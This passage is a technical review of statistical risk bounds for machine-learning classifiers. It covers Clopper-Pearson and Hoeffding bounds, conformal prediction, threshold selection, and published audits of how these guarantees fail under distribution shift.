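2. Pick a threshold t and count the accepted cases, m, and the wrong outputs among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk from m and k.
4. Use the threshold only if the bound is no higher than the permitted risk, which has to come from a safety analysis.

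Clopper and Pearson published the standard bound for step 3 in 1934. It is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The bound b therefore solves

P(k or fewer errors in m cases, if each is wrong with probability b) = δ.

If no accepted case is wrong, this becomes (1 − b)^m = δ. For 3,000 accepted cases and δ = 5%, the bound b is then about 0.10%. If three of the 3,000 are wrong, the bound is about 0.26%. In the worked example, the observed selective risk is 0.43% and the bound is 0.56%.

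The 95% confidence applies to the calibration, not the inputs. If many engineers each drew their own calibration cases, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true selective risk. The rest would get a bound that is too low and have no way of knowing it.

The same formula can bound the share of errors that are missed, but only wrong outputs count as cases. The worked example has only 200 of them, so the 95% upper bound is about 25%, compared with the observed 20%.

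A simpler alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed error rate:

b = k / m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses both bounds to filter answers from language models, and recommends Hoeffding's when the exact calculation takes too long. But Hoeffding's bound is a poor choice when errors are rare. With no errors in 3,000 cases, it gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the error rate, which is 22 times the Clopper-Pearson bound. Its margin is the same at every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where counts vary most.

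### Choosing among several thresholds

The bound holds for a threshold chosen before anyone looks at the calibration results. An engineer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most inputs has 20 chances to be misled. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 5% / 20 = 0.25%, the bound for 3,000 cases without an error rises from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the bound for three errors rises from 0.26% to 0.40%. The bound grows slowly as more thresholds are tried, and with 1,001 of them the no-error bound is 0.33%.

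*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tests fewer thresholds. Its algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sorts the calibration cases by confidence and tries the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. This takes 13 steps for 5,000 cases, so each step gets a thirteenth of δ. With a target of 1% on CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, it accepted 59% of images at a target of 2%, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

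However, the published bounds look too low for 99.9% confidence. In the CIFAR-10 run, the algorithm accepted about 3,911 calibration images, of which 31 were misclassified, and reported a bound of 0.99%. The formula gives about 1.5% when δ is 0.1% / 13. A bound of 0.99% has a confidence of only about 88%, even for a single threshold. The proof also treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although each depends on the result before it. Dividing δ by 13 is still a large enough correction if the true selective risk never falls as the threshold loosens.

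*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis to disprove is that the selective risk exceeds the permitted level. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly at that level. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.3% and three of 3,000 accepted cases are wrong. A risk of 0.3% would produce nine errors on average, and three or fewer only 2.1% of the time. The threshold therefore passes at δ = 5%, but it would fail if it were one of 20 candidates, because each would then have to pass at 5%/20 = 0.25%.

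They also describe a way to avoid the correction. The engineer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Wang and colleagues select their threshold in nearly the same way, by requiring the bound to hold at every stricter threshold too. Taken literally, their rule would accept nothing, because the strictest thresholds accept too few cases for the bound to hold. Even with no errors, ten accepted cases give a 95% bound of 26%. The search therefore has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25.

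The framework can control several risks at once, so an engineer could use it to limit both pedestrian errors and needless rejections. A setting is then accepted only if it passes the test for every risk. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the system was set to limit false rejections of familiar images to 5%, and it rejected more than 99% of a set of ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar. Only the 5% limit is guaranteed, because the calibration images were all familiar.

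*ShiftGuard* applies the Bonferroni correction to 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at an overall confidence of 95%. With 250 calibration images, the lowest possible upper bound on the error rate is 3.4%, which requires the system to accept every image and make no errors. Two of the five scores could not meet a 5% target with that many images. With 1,000 images, the entropy score met the target and accepted 84.8% of the test images. Its observed error rate was 2.05%, less than half the 5% allowed, so the cautious bound reduced coverage somewhat.

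### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction also uses calibration cases, but it returns a set of classes instead of accepting or rejecting one. In the common "split" version, a developer first chooses a score for how badly a class fits an input, such as one minus its softmax probability. The remaining steps for a set coverage of 90% are:

1. Compute the score of the true class for each of n calibration cases.
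2. Sort these scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than that value.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new case together with the calibration cases would not change their joint probability. Ignoring ties, the score of the new case's true class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% probability of falling within the first 90. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one needs larger sets.

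*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the corresponding risk, miscoverage, as the probability that the prediction set leaves out the true answer. Miscoverage is averaged over all inputs, whereas selective risk counts only accepted ones. Suppose a system accepts an output when the set contains a single class and rejects it otherwise. Out of 1,000 inputs, 100 get a single, wrong class and 900 get a large set that contains the true one. The sets meet a 90% coverage guarantee, but every accepted output is wrong.

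The guarantee still limits the residual error rate to 10% on average, because an output can only be accepted and wrong if its set misses the truth. If the system accepts 80% of inputs, at most 10 / 80, or 12.5%, of the accepted outputs are wrong. To guarantee the worked example's selective risk of 0.43% at its coverage of 93.5%, the sets would have to contain the truth 99.6% of the time.

Angelopoulos, Bates and other co-authors later extended the idea to other kinds of loss under the name conformal risk control. The method requires a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. The residual error rate meets this condition, because a looser threshold can only add accepted errors. Selective risk doesn't, because a looser threshold can also add many right outputs and so lower the share of wrong ones. For the residual error rate, the rule is to choose the loosest threshold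 with

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted rate,

where n counts all calibration cases, accepted or not. In the worked example the left side is 41 / 10,001, or 0.41%. This is barely higher than the observed 0.40%, because the guarantee is weaker than a Clopper-Pearson bound. It holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, and the one actually drawn may leave the system above the permitted rate.

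### A separate bound for each situation

All these guarantees average over easy and hard conditions. The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, computes a separate bound for each kind of situation. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe its two parts:

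- A decision tree sorts inputs by conditions that a person can understand, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. Each end point, or leaf, gets an upper bound on the error rate from calibration cases that played no part in building the tree.
- A scope check estimates whether the system is operating outside its intended conditions, for instance by comparing a car's GPS position with the permitted area.

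The wrapper needs no access to the network's interior. It can also use information the network never receives, such as the reading from a rain sensor. A made-up tree for pedestrian detection shows how the bounds depend on the amount of data:

| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 3,000 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Rain, pedestrian within 15 metres | 600 | 3 | 0.50% | 1.3% |
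| Rain, pedestrian beyond 15 metres | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% |

If the permitted error rate is 1%, the system accepts outputs only in dry daylight. It rejects outputs for nearby pedestrians in the rain, even though their observed error rate is 0.50%, because 600 cases are too few to establish that the true rate is below 1%. With more data from rainy days, the system might accept these outputs without any change to the network.

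The bound jumps when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways of smoothing such jumps in simulated pedestrian detection. Averaging many trees in a random forest looked most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and slower than a single tree.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to flow cytometry, in which a machine passes blood cells one at a time through laser beams and records the light they give off. Small neural networks classified each cell, for instance as a lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) or something else. The data came from 100 healthy donors, and the calibration set held 2,294,156 cells from 33 of them. Each leaf had a confidence level of 99%.

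The measure of performance was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right). The lymphocyte network was wrong on about 0.47% of cells, and stating that figure for every cell would give a score of 0.00468. A wrapper that used only the brightness of the cell markers lowered the score to 0.00311, and adding the network's answer lowered it to 0.00286. The tree therefore separated risky cells from safe ones fairly well.

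The number of cells makes the bounds look more certain than they are. Cells from one donor share the same blood, staining and machine settings, so one badly prepared sample can cause thousands of errors at once. A bound on that kind of failure depends on the number of samples. Even if none of the 33 calibration samples had failed as a whole, the 99% upper bound on the share of future samples that fail this way would be 13%.

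The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be about 40%. Jöckel and colleagues didn't build the scope check, because all their samples came from the intended scope. A hospital would need one, since a patient with leukaemia may have cells unlike any from a healthy donor.

### Language models that check answers

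Developers often use one language model to judge whether another has answered a question correctly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that lets the judging model abstain when its verdict is too uncertain. The system accepts a verdict if its entropy is below a first threshold. Otherwise, it searches the web, and the model judges again using the results. The system accepts the second verdict if its entropy is below a second threshold; otherwise, it leaves the question to a person.

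They calibrated the two thresholds on half of 2,000 questions from each of four collections, using Clopper-Pearson bounds at 95% confidence, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives average results for one judging model, Qwen3-8B, on two of the collections.

| Permitted error rate | TriviaQA, accepted | TriviaQA, wrong among accepted | HotpotQA, accepted | HotpotQA, wrong among accepted |
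|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3% | 0% | – |
| 10% | 63% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| 15% | 91% | 14% | 49% | 13% |
| 20% | 100% | 16% | 74% | 18% |

On TriviaQA, the model is wrong 16% of the time, so at a permitted error rate of 20% the system accepts every verdict. At 5%, it accepts only one verdict in eight on TriviaQA and almost none on HotpotQA. A guarantee can't make a weak judge useful, but it stops the system from accepting verdicts that the data don't support. The web search helped a great deal in some cases. On Natural Questions, another collection, it raised the share of accepted verdicts from 7% to 82% at a permitted error rate of 20%.

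The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results come from searching up to a million pairs without correcting for the search. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a corrected version. For 1,000 accepted verdicts without an error, correcting for a million pairs raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.30% to 1.7%. Error rates averaged over 100 splits stayed within the permitted limits, but these averages don't show that at least 95% of calibrations met the target. A language model also produced the "true" labels in these results by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers disagreement with that model.

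### The data needed for rare failures

Safety engineers work with limits far below permitted error rates of 5% or 20%. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) list typical limits in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. For a part that operates only on demand, the strictest of the four safety integrity levels allows one failure in 10,000 uses. Road vehicles should fail at most once in 100 million driving hours, and a key aircraft component less than once in a billion flight hours.

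With no errors, halving the Clopper-Pearson bound takes about twice as many cases, while halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many. The table gives the number of independent accepted cases, all correct, that an engineer needs for 99% confidence.

| Bound on selective risk | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
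| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A single error raises the required number of cases from 4.6 billion to about 6.6 billion. A hospital could collect 4,600 labelled scans, and a large screening programme perhaps 46,000. But if a car produces one independent case per hour of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive non-stop for about 525 years to collect 4.6 billion. Recording more images per hour doesn't help much, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

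The unit of an error rate also matters, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every error caused a failure, an error rate of one in a billion images would mean 3.6 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 3,600 times the limit for road vehicles. In practice most errors cause no accident, but an engineer has to show how often they do before converting errors per image into failures per hour.

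Goldman and Tsotsos argue that even an enormous image collection wouldn't be enough. The bounds assume a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, but researchers usually fill quotas for each class from search engines or their own photographs. They make an exception for images produced by a known process. For example, all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample if its X-rays change little from year to year and the system will be used only there. This is probably the most practical way to get a valid bound, although it can guarantee only modest error rates and each hospital needs its own sample.

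### A proposal for statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems against numerical limits, as aviation authorities do. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then have to show with a statistical test that the system stays below the limit. The paper's example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

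The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes a sample of correctly classified images and makes many random variations of each, for example by adding glare or noise. For each variation, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. If an image's values follow a normal curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the confidence would cross a dangerous level. gRoMA averages these estimates over the images and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

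Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. Their example is one in a billion at 99% confidence, for which the inequality, applied directly, requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

Using the normal curve reduces the number of variations needed per image, but only by assuming that the values follow it. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the curve, while the most extreme of 1,000 variations typically lies a little over three. A thousand values can therefore look normal and still come from a distribution whose far tail is a thousand times as heavy. Levy and Perl call this dependence on normality the most critical threat to the framework. They cite a comparison with exact counts in which RoMA's estimates differed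 by at most 0.17 percentage points, even though the values were not normal. An error of 0.17 points is small enough when the failure rate is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the proposed limit.

The certificate would also cover less than its name suggests. gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses even without added noise. The test also gives a probability per varied image, while the limit is a rate per hour. Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work. Their strongest idea is that an authority should set and publish the limit before the developer runs any test. This would work equally well with Clopper-Pearson bounds and a more modest limit.

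### Averages and individual inputs

Every bound so far describes a population, but a patient wants to know the chance that the result for her own scan is wrong. *ShiftGuard* states that its guarantee doesn't apply to individual images.

A guarantee for each input would need evidence about that input. If the inputs have continuous features, no calibration case exactly matches a new input, so the data are equally compatible with the classifier being right or wrong on it. A method that has to be valid in both cases can only reject the input or return a prediction set too large to be useful.

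The statistician Rina Foygel Barber and her co-authors proved that a weaker goal runs into nearly the same difficulty. Suppose a method must return sets that contain the truth at least 90% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. One way is to demand a set coverage of 99% overall, because even if all the misses, 1% of the population, fell into a single group of 10%, that group would still have a set coverage of 90%. They showed that without assumptions about the source of the data, no method can do much better than this crude solution. For groups of 1%, the overall set coverage has to be 99.9%, and it approaches 100% as the groups shrink towards single inputs.

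The same arithmetic applies to rejection. If all 40 missed errors in the worked example came from a group of 100 people with a rare eye condition, the system would give 40% of that group a wrong answer, and the overall bound would still hold.

An engineer can get guarantees for groups named in advance, but they require a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that the selective risk in one group is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error. Showing it for 20 groups at once takes about 6,000 such cases in each group, or 120,000 in total. A guarantee for a single input requires an assumption as well as data, for example that similar inputs have similar chances of error. The engineer then has to define "similar", and a photograph of a dog may be similar to one of a cat under that definition.

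## Tests of statistical guarantees under changed conditions

A Clopper-Pearson bound or a conformal prediction set is valid if future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Researchers have begun to audit these guarantees when the sources differ. They calibrate a rule many times on different draws of data, apply each resulting threshold to labelled test cases, and count how often the error rate exceeds the stated limit.

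### An audit of four threshold rules

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), Zhou and Wang compared four rules for choosing a threshold. Each rule sorts the calibration cases by uncertainty and keeps the loosest threshold that meets a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. The uncorrected rule applies this limit to the observed error rate. The other three apply it to an upper bound on that rate, with a 10% chance of failure and a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds. They use the Hoeffding bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound, and a betting bound, which rules out an error rate once a gambler betting against it would have won more than luck can explain.

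The tests used synthetic scores and two real datasets. One has sound recordings of seven types of machine, where an error is a missed fault. The other has 800 real photographs and 700 fakes from seven image generators, where an error is a fake accepted as real. The table gives part of the synthetic results, with 200 calibration cases and 100 runs per row.

| Errors before rejection | Permitted risk | Uncorrected: coverage | Uncorrected: runs over the limit | Hoeffding: coverage | Clopper-Pearson: coverage | Betting: coverage |
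|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 84.7% | 49% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 0% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% | 59% | 0% | 48.1% | 43.6% |

None of the three bounds exceeded its limit in these runs. The uncorrected rule did badly because an observed error rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it, and because the rule doesn't correct for trying many thresholds. More calibration cases would make the overruns smaller but not necessarily rarer.

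The tighter bounds recover a lot of coverage. With 200 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the Clopper-Pearson rule requires 73 accepted cases without an error, while the Hoeffding rule requires 380, more than the calibration set contains. On the real collections, split at random, the uncorrected rule exceeded its limit in 34–52% of runs on images and 20–68% on sounds. The rules with bounds exceeded it in at most 2% of runs, but Clopper-Pearson accepted only 10% of the images at a permitted risk of 20%, and almost none of the sounds.

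### Random and grouped splits

The uncorrected rule is invalid because it fails even when calibration and test cases come from the same source. The Clopper-Pearson rule is valid, but it can fail when its assumption is false. To tell these failures apart, Zhou and Wang ran the same rules on the same data with two kinds of split. A random split mixes all groups into both calibration and test. A grouped split calibrates on some groups and tests on others, as when a factory installs a new type of machine. Frequent overruns on random splits indicate a faulty rule or faulty code. If they appear only on grouped splits, the cause is the lack of exchangeability.

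The table shows the share of runs that exceeded the limit for six synthetic groups, which differ in how often errors occur and how well the score detects them. A valid rule may exceed its limit in up to 10% of runs.

| Rule and permitted risk | Random split | Grouped split | Grouped split, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
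| Clopper-Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Uncorrected, 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

The first row is weak evidence, since a true rate of 10% could easily produce 11 overruns in 100 runs. The overruns at the two looser Clopper-Pearson limits are too frequent to be easily explained by such a rate. Results on real data were mixed. On sounds, with a permitted risk of 40%, Clopper-Pearson exceeded the limit in 18–26% of grouped runs for three of the four scores tested. On images, it exceeded the limit in 2% of runs at a permitted risk of 10% and in 6% at 20%, both within the allowance.

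But that average over splits is misleading for images. In 100 grouped runs at a permitted risk of 20%, the rule stayed within its limit whenever the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. If each choice of three test generators is equally likely, these rates average about 10%, which is the allowed rate. An operator who receives fakes only from the three hardest generators would exceed the limit every time.

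The last column of the table shows the results of a cautious fix that computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest. This reduced the overruns, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% with Clopper-Pearson at a 10% limit. The fix also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups.

### Supply-chain predictions during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a naturally occurring shift. Each of eight tasks was to predict one field in a company's supply-chain records, such as the payment terms or the shipping point. Lee trained boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, used half of the records from February to July to calibrate prediction sets for 90% set coverage, and tested the sets on later records. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions. Its last column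 gives the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

| Task | Set coverage, February–July | Set coverage, after July | Drop in points | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
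| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Lee calls the last five tasks robust, but four of them fell below the 90% target, and only the sales office task kept its set coverage. Every task had at least 35,000 calibration cases, so too little calibration data can't be the reason. In an earlier split that used only pre-pandemic data, the drops in coverage were 6 to 143 times smaller.

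On the worst tasks, the models became more confident and the prediction sets shrank as set coverage collapsed. This is especially dangerous for a system that accepts an output when the set contains a single class, because it could accept more outputs as more of them become wrong.

Lee proposes treating heavy reliance on one feature as a warning sign, with a provisional alarm level of 40% of total importance. A developer can compute the feature's share of importance before installing the system. Over 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the drop in set coverage. Two of the three worst tasks relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test records.

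The evidence for the 40% level is weaker than this correlation suggests. Lee chose the level using the eight supply-chain tasks, and only four of the eight outside data sets had a documented real shift. Among those four, it flagged one that lost 82 points and missed one that lost 16. The correlation on the supply-chain tasks was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43), so this warning sign is of little use for a camera system. It is best treated as a reason to examine a boosted-tree model more closely.

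### Classes that lose protection

Suppose there are 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the prediction sets include the true class for every image except the 100 of pedestrians. Coverage is exactly 90%, so the system meets a 90% coverage guarantee.

This can happen without a shift, but it makes a shift more harmful. If pedestrians appear in 30% of a street's images instead of 10%, set coverage falls to 70%, even though the classifier handles each image as before.

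Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found a milder version of this pattern in three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They calibrated the sets for 90% set coverage on photographs from ImageNet, then tested them on about 50 drawings of each of the same 1,000 classes.

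Average set coverage fell only to about 86%, but in each family the worst class had coverage of about zero, and 10–12% of classes were below 70%. If every class had a true coverage of 90%, almost none would fall below 70% by chance. The average stayed high because the sets contained the true class 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was right. They contained it only 65–75% of the time when the first choice was wrong, and the worst classes consist mostly of images where it was wrong.

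Results on photographs didn't show which classes would fail on drawings. A class's accuracy, confidence and set coverage on photographs each had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with its set coverage on drawings. Calibrating each class separately on photographs therefore left the worst class with zero coverage on drawings. Larger models were more accurate, but 10–13% of classes still had coverage below 70%. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% increased the coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the sets contained an average of 453 classes.

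The study measured prediction sets rather than harm, and drawings are an unusual input for most systems. Even so, it shows that a good average after a shift does not mean each class is still protected.

### Weighting the calibration cases

An engineer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct the calibration by weighting the cases. Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration cases consist of 900 in clear weather, with two errors, and 100 in fog, with three errors. The observed selective risk is 0.5%. If half of the accepted inputs in use are foggy, each foggy case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each clear one 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and the weighted risk is 1.6%.

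Weighting works for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error for any given input doesn't. If the new fog is thicker, the three errors no longer represent it. If the calibration data contain no fog, weighting can't correct for its absence. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted cases are worth about 360 unweighted ones, because the estimate depends so heavily on the 100 foggy cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise warns that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that errors in estimated weights need separate control.

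Having to estimate the weights can greatly reduce how often a guarantee can be issued. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that either certifies both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage after a covariate shift, or issues no certificate. In 1,024 synthetic settings, it issued certificates in 583 when given the exact weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. Neither version violated its limits. A simpler method that used plug-in estimates without a joint guarantee clearly violated them in 662 settings.

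Even the version with estimated weights requires the engineer to divide the inputs into categories in advance and assume that only the frequencies of those categories change. When Liu and colleagues calibrated a question-answering system on one standard dataset and applied it to questions about news articles, the procedure did not certify it. This avoided an unsupported guarantee but left the operator without a certified system.

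### Bounds for a limited shift

Weights can't correct a shift that changes how each class looks, such as a new camera with more noise. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta derive a bound for this case that requires inputs from the new conditions but no labels for them. They make three assumptions:

- The classes are as common as before.
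- Within each class, the inputs have moved by at most a distance ρ.
- The classifier's margin, the lead of the true class's logit over its strongest rival, changes by at most L per unit of distance.

The method treats the classifier's own answers on the new inputs as if they were true labels and calibrates on them. Set coverage is then at least

nominal set coverage − loss on the original data − L × ρ.

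The loss counts each error as 1 and each narrowly right answer as a fraction. The guaranteed figure is 65% if the nominal set coverage is 90%, the loss is 0.05 and L × ρ is 0.2. With the same loss and L × ρ, no nominal level can raise the guaranteed figure above 75%. The engineer also has to know ρ before seeing any labels, which may be possible for a sensor with a known noise limit but isn't for a new type of vehicle.

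Calibrating on the classifier's own answers works poorly because the resulting sets almost never contain more than one class. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the answer with a random class when the classifier is unsure, which makes the sets larger. The target in their experiments was 80%. "True labels" means calibration with correct labels from the new conditions.

| Images and noise level | Original calibration | Random-class method | Classes per set | True labels | Classes per set |
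|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.7 | 72.1% | 90.1% | 0.97 | 79.8% | 0.81 |
| Digits, 1.6 | 37.2% | 75.7% | 2.65 | 80.4% | 3.18 |
| Digits, 2.0 | 23.9% | 52.5% | 2.27 | 80.3% | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 93.1% | 15.2 | 79.6% | 5.76 |

The method improves on the original calibration in every row, but it corrects by the wrong amount. On CIFAR-100 it produces sets nearly three times as large as necessary, and on the noisiest digits it misses the target by 27 points. An operator without labels could not tell which error had occurred.

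### Fresh labels

An engineer who has labelled cases from the new conditions can recalibrate the quantifier on them without modelling how the inputs changed. This restores the guarantee for as long as those conditions last.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many cases are needed to certify that selective risk is within a permitted limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, the true risk is 5%, and the engineer wants 95% confidence. For an 80% chance that the Clopper-Pearson test succeeds, the engineer needs 179 accepted cases. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 cases per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true risk in each group is 9%, the number rises to 13,407 per group. A shift that pushes the risk close to the limit therefore means that recalibration needs many more labelled cases, and the system has to reject those groups entirely until enough labels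 arrive.

Separate calibration for each class has a similar minimum, which is nine labelled cases per class for 90% set coverage. With only five, the threshold would be the sixth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every class. In Sharma and Dutta's test on drawings, 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in all, raised coverage of the worst class from zero to about 53%. Using all the labels available for calibration raised it to 75%, with an average of 39 classes per set instead of 27.

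Fresh labels can also be used to train a second model that finds where the old one fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split the newly labelled cases into two parts. They use the first to train an "audit model" to predict whether the old classifier is right on a given input. They use the second to calibrate prediction sets that draw on the audit model's output, so that inputs on which the old classifier often fails get larger sets. They tested this with 200 to 5,000 labelled cases, including tissue images, 90% from the original hospital and 10% from another.

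In these tests, ordinary recalibration reached 90% coverage on average but covered too few of the hard inputs. The audited method covered more of them, and its prediction sets were not much larger on average. With only two classes, a larger set contains both, which amounts to rejecting the input, so the extra rejections are among the hard inputs.

One version of the method also has a guarantee for hard inputs, but it weakens when the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group. The guarantee can fall short by 1.1 times the share of all inputs that the model misplaces, divided by the hard group's share. If the model misplaces 5% of inputs and the hard group makes up 20%, the guarantee for that group can drop by 27.5 points, from 90% to 62.5%. The evidence for better results on hard inputs is therefore mostly experimental.

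When conditions keep changing, an adaptive method can adjust the threshold each time a true label arrives. Lee tried this on the three worst supply-chain tasks and recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of set coverage. But for sales groups, the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups, too many to be useful. Retraining every quarter raised set coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions but only 2 for sales groups.

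### Monitoring the assumption

Defenders of these guarantees can fairly reply that none of the audits refutes a theorem. The theorems assume exchangeable cases, so a test on cases that aren't exchangeable can't contradict them. On Zhou and Wang's random splits, the three bounds had only four overruns in 6,600 runs, which supports this reply. Careful researchers also state the limits of their results. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift and treats its test on a newer ImageNet collection only as a stress test. An explicit assumption is also an advantage over a plain softmax threshold, because an operator knows what to check.

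A conformal test martingale continuously checks whether cases are exchangeable. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new case, winning when the scores depart from the pattern expected of exchangeable cases. It raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the cases are exchangeable.

Real data can set off such an alarm when nothing has gone wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a monitor of this kind on five streams of forecasts. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs on clean real data, but in at most one of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic data. The alarms were correct, because successive values in a real stream depend on each other and so aren't exchangeable. But an operator can't use an alarm that always sounds to detect a rise in the error rate. Standard shift detectors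 had the same weakness in Lee's study. They flagged all eight tasks, including the one that lost 0.1 points, and the size of their signal had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of set coverage.

A monitor can also miss a real change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs sudden changes in the data that no conformal test martingale can detect, because the new scores still rank among the old ones as if nothing had changed. Nobody knows how often similar changes occur in practice. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a doubt about monitors for models that keep adapting while in use, because the monitor relies on scores that the adapting model itself produces.

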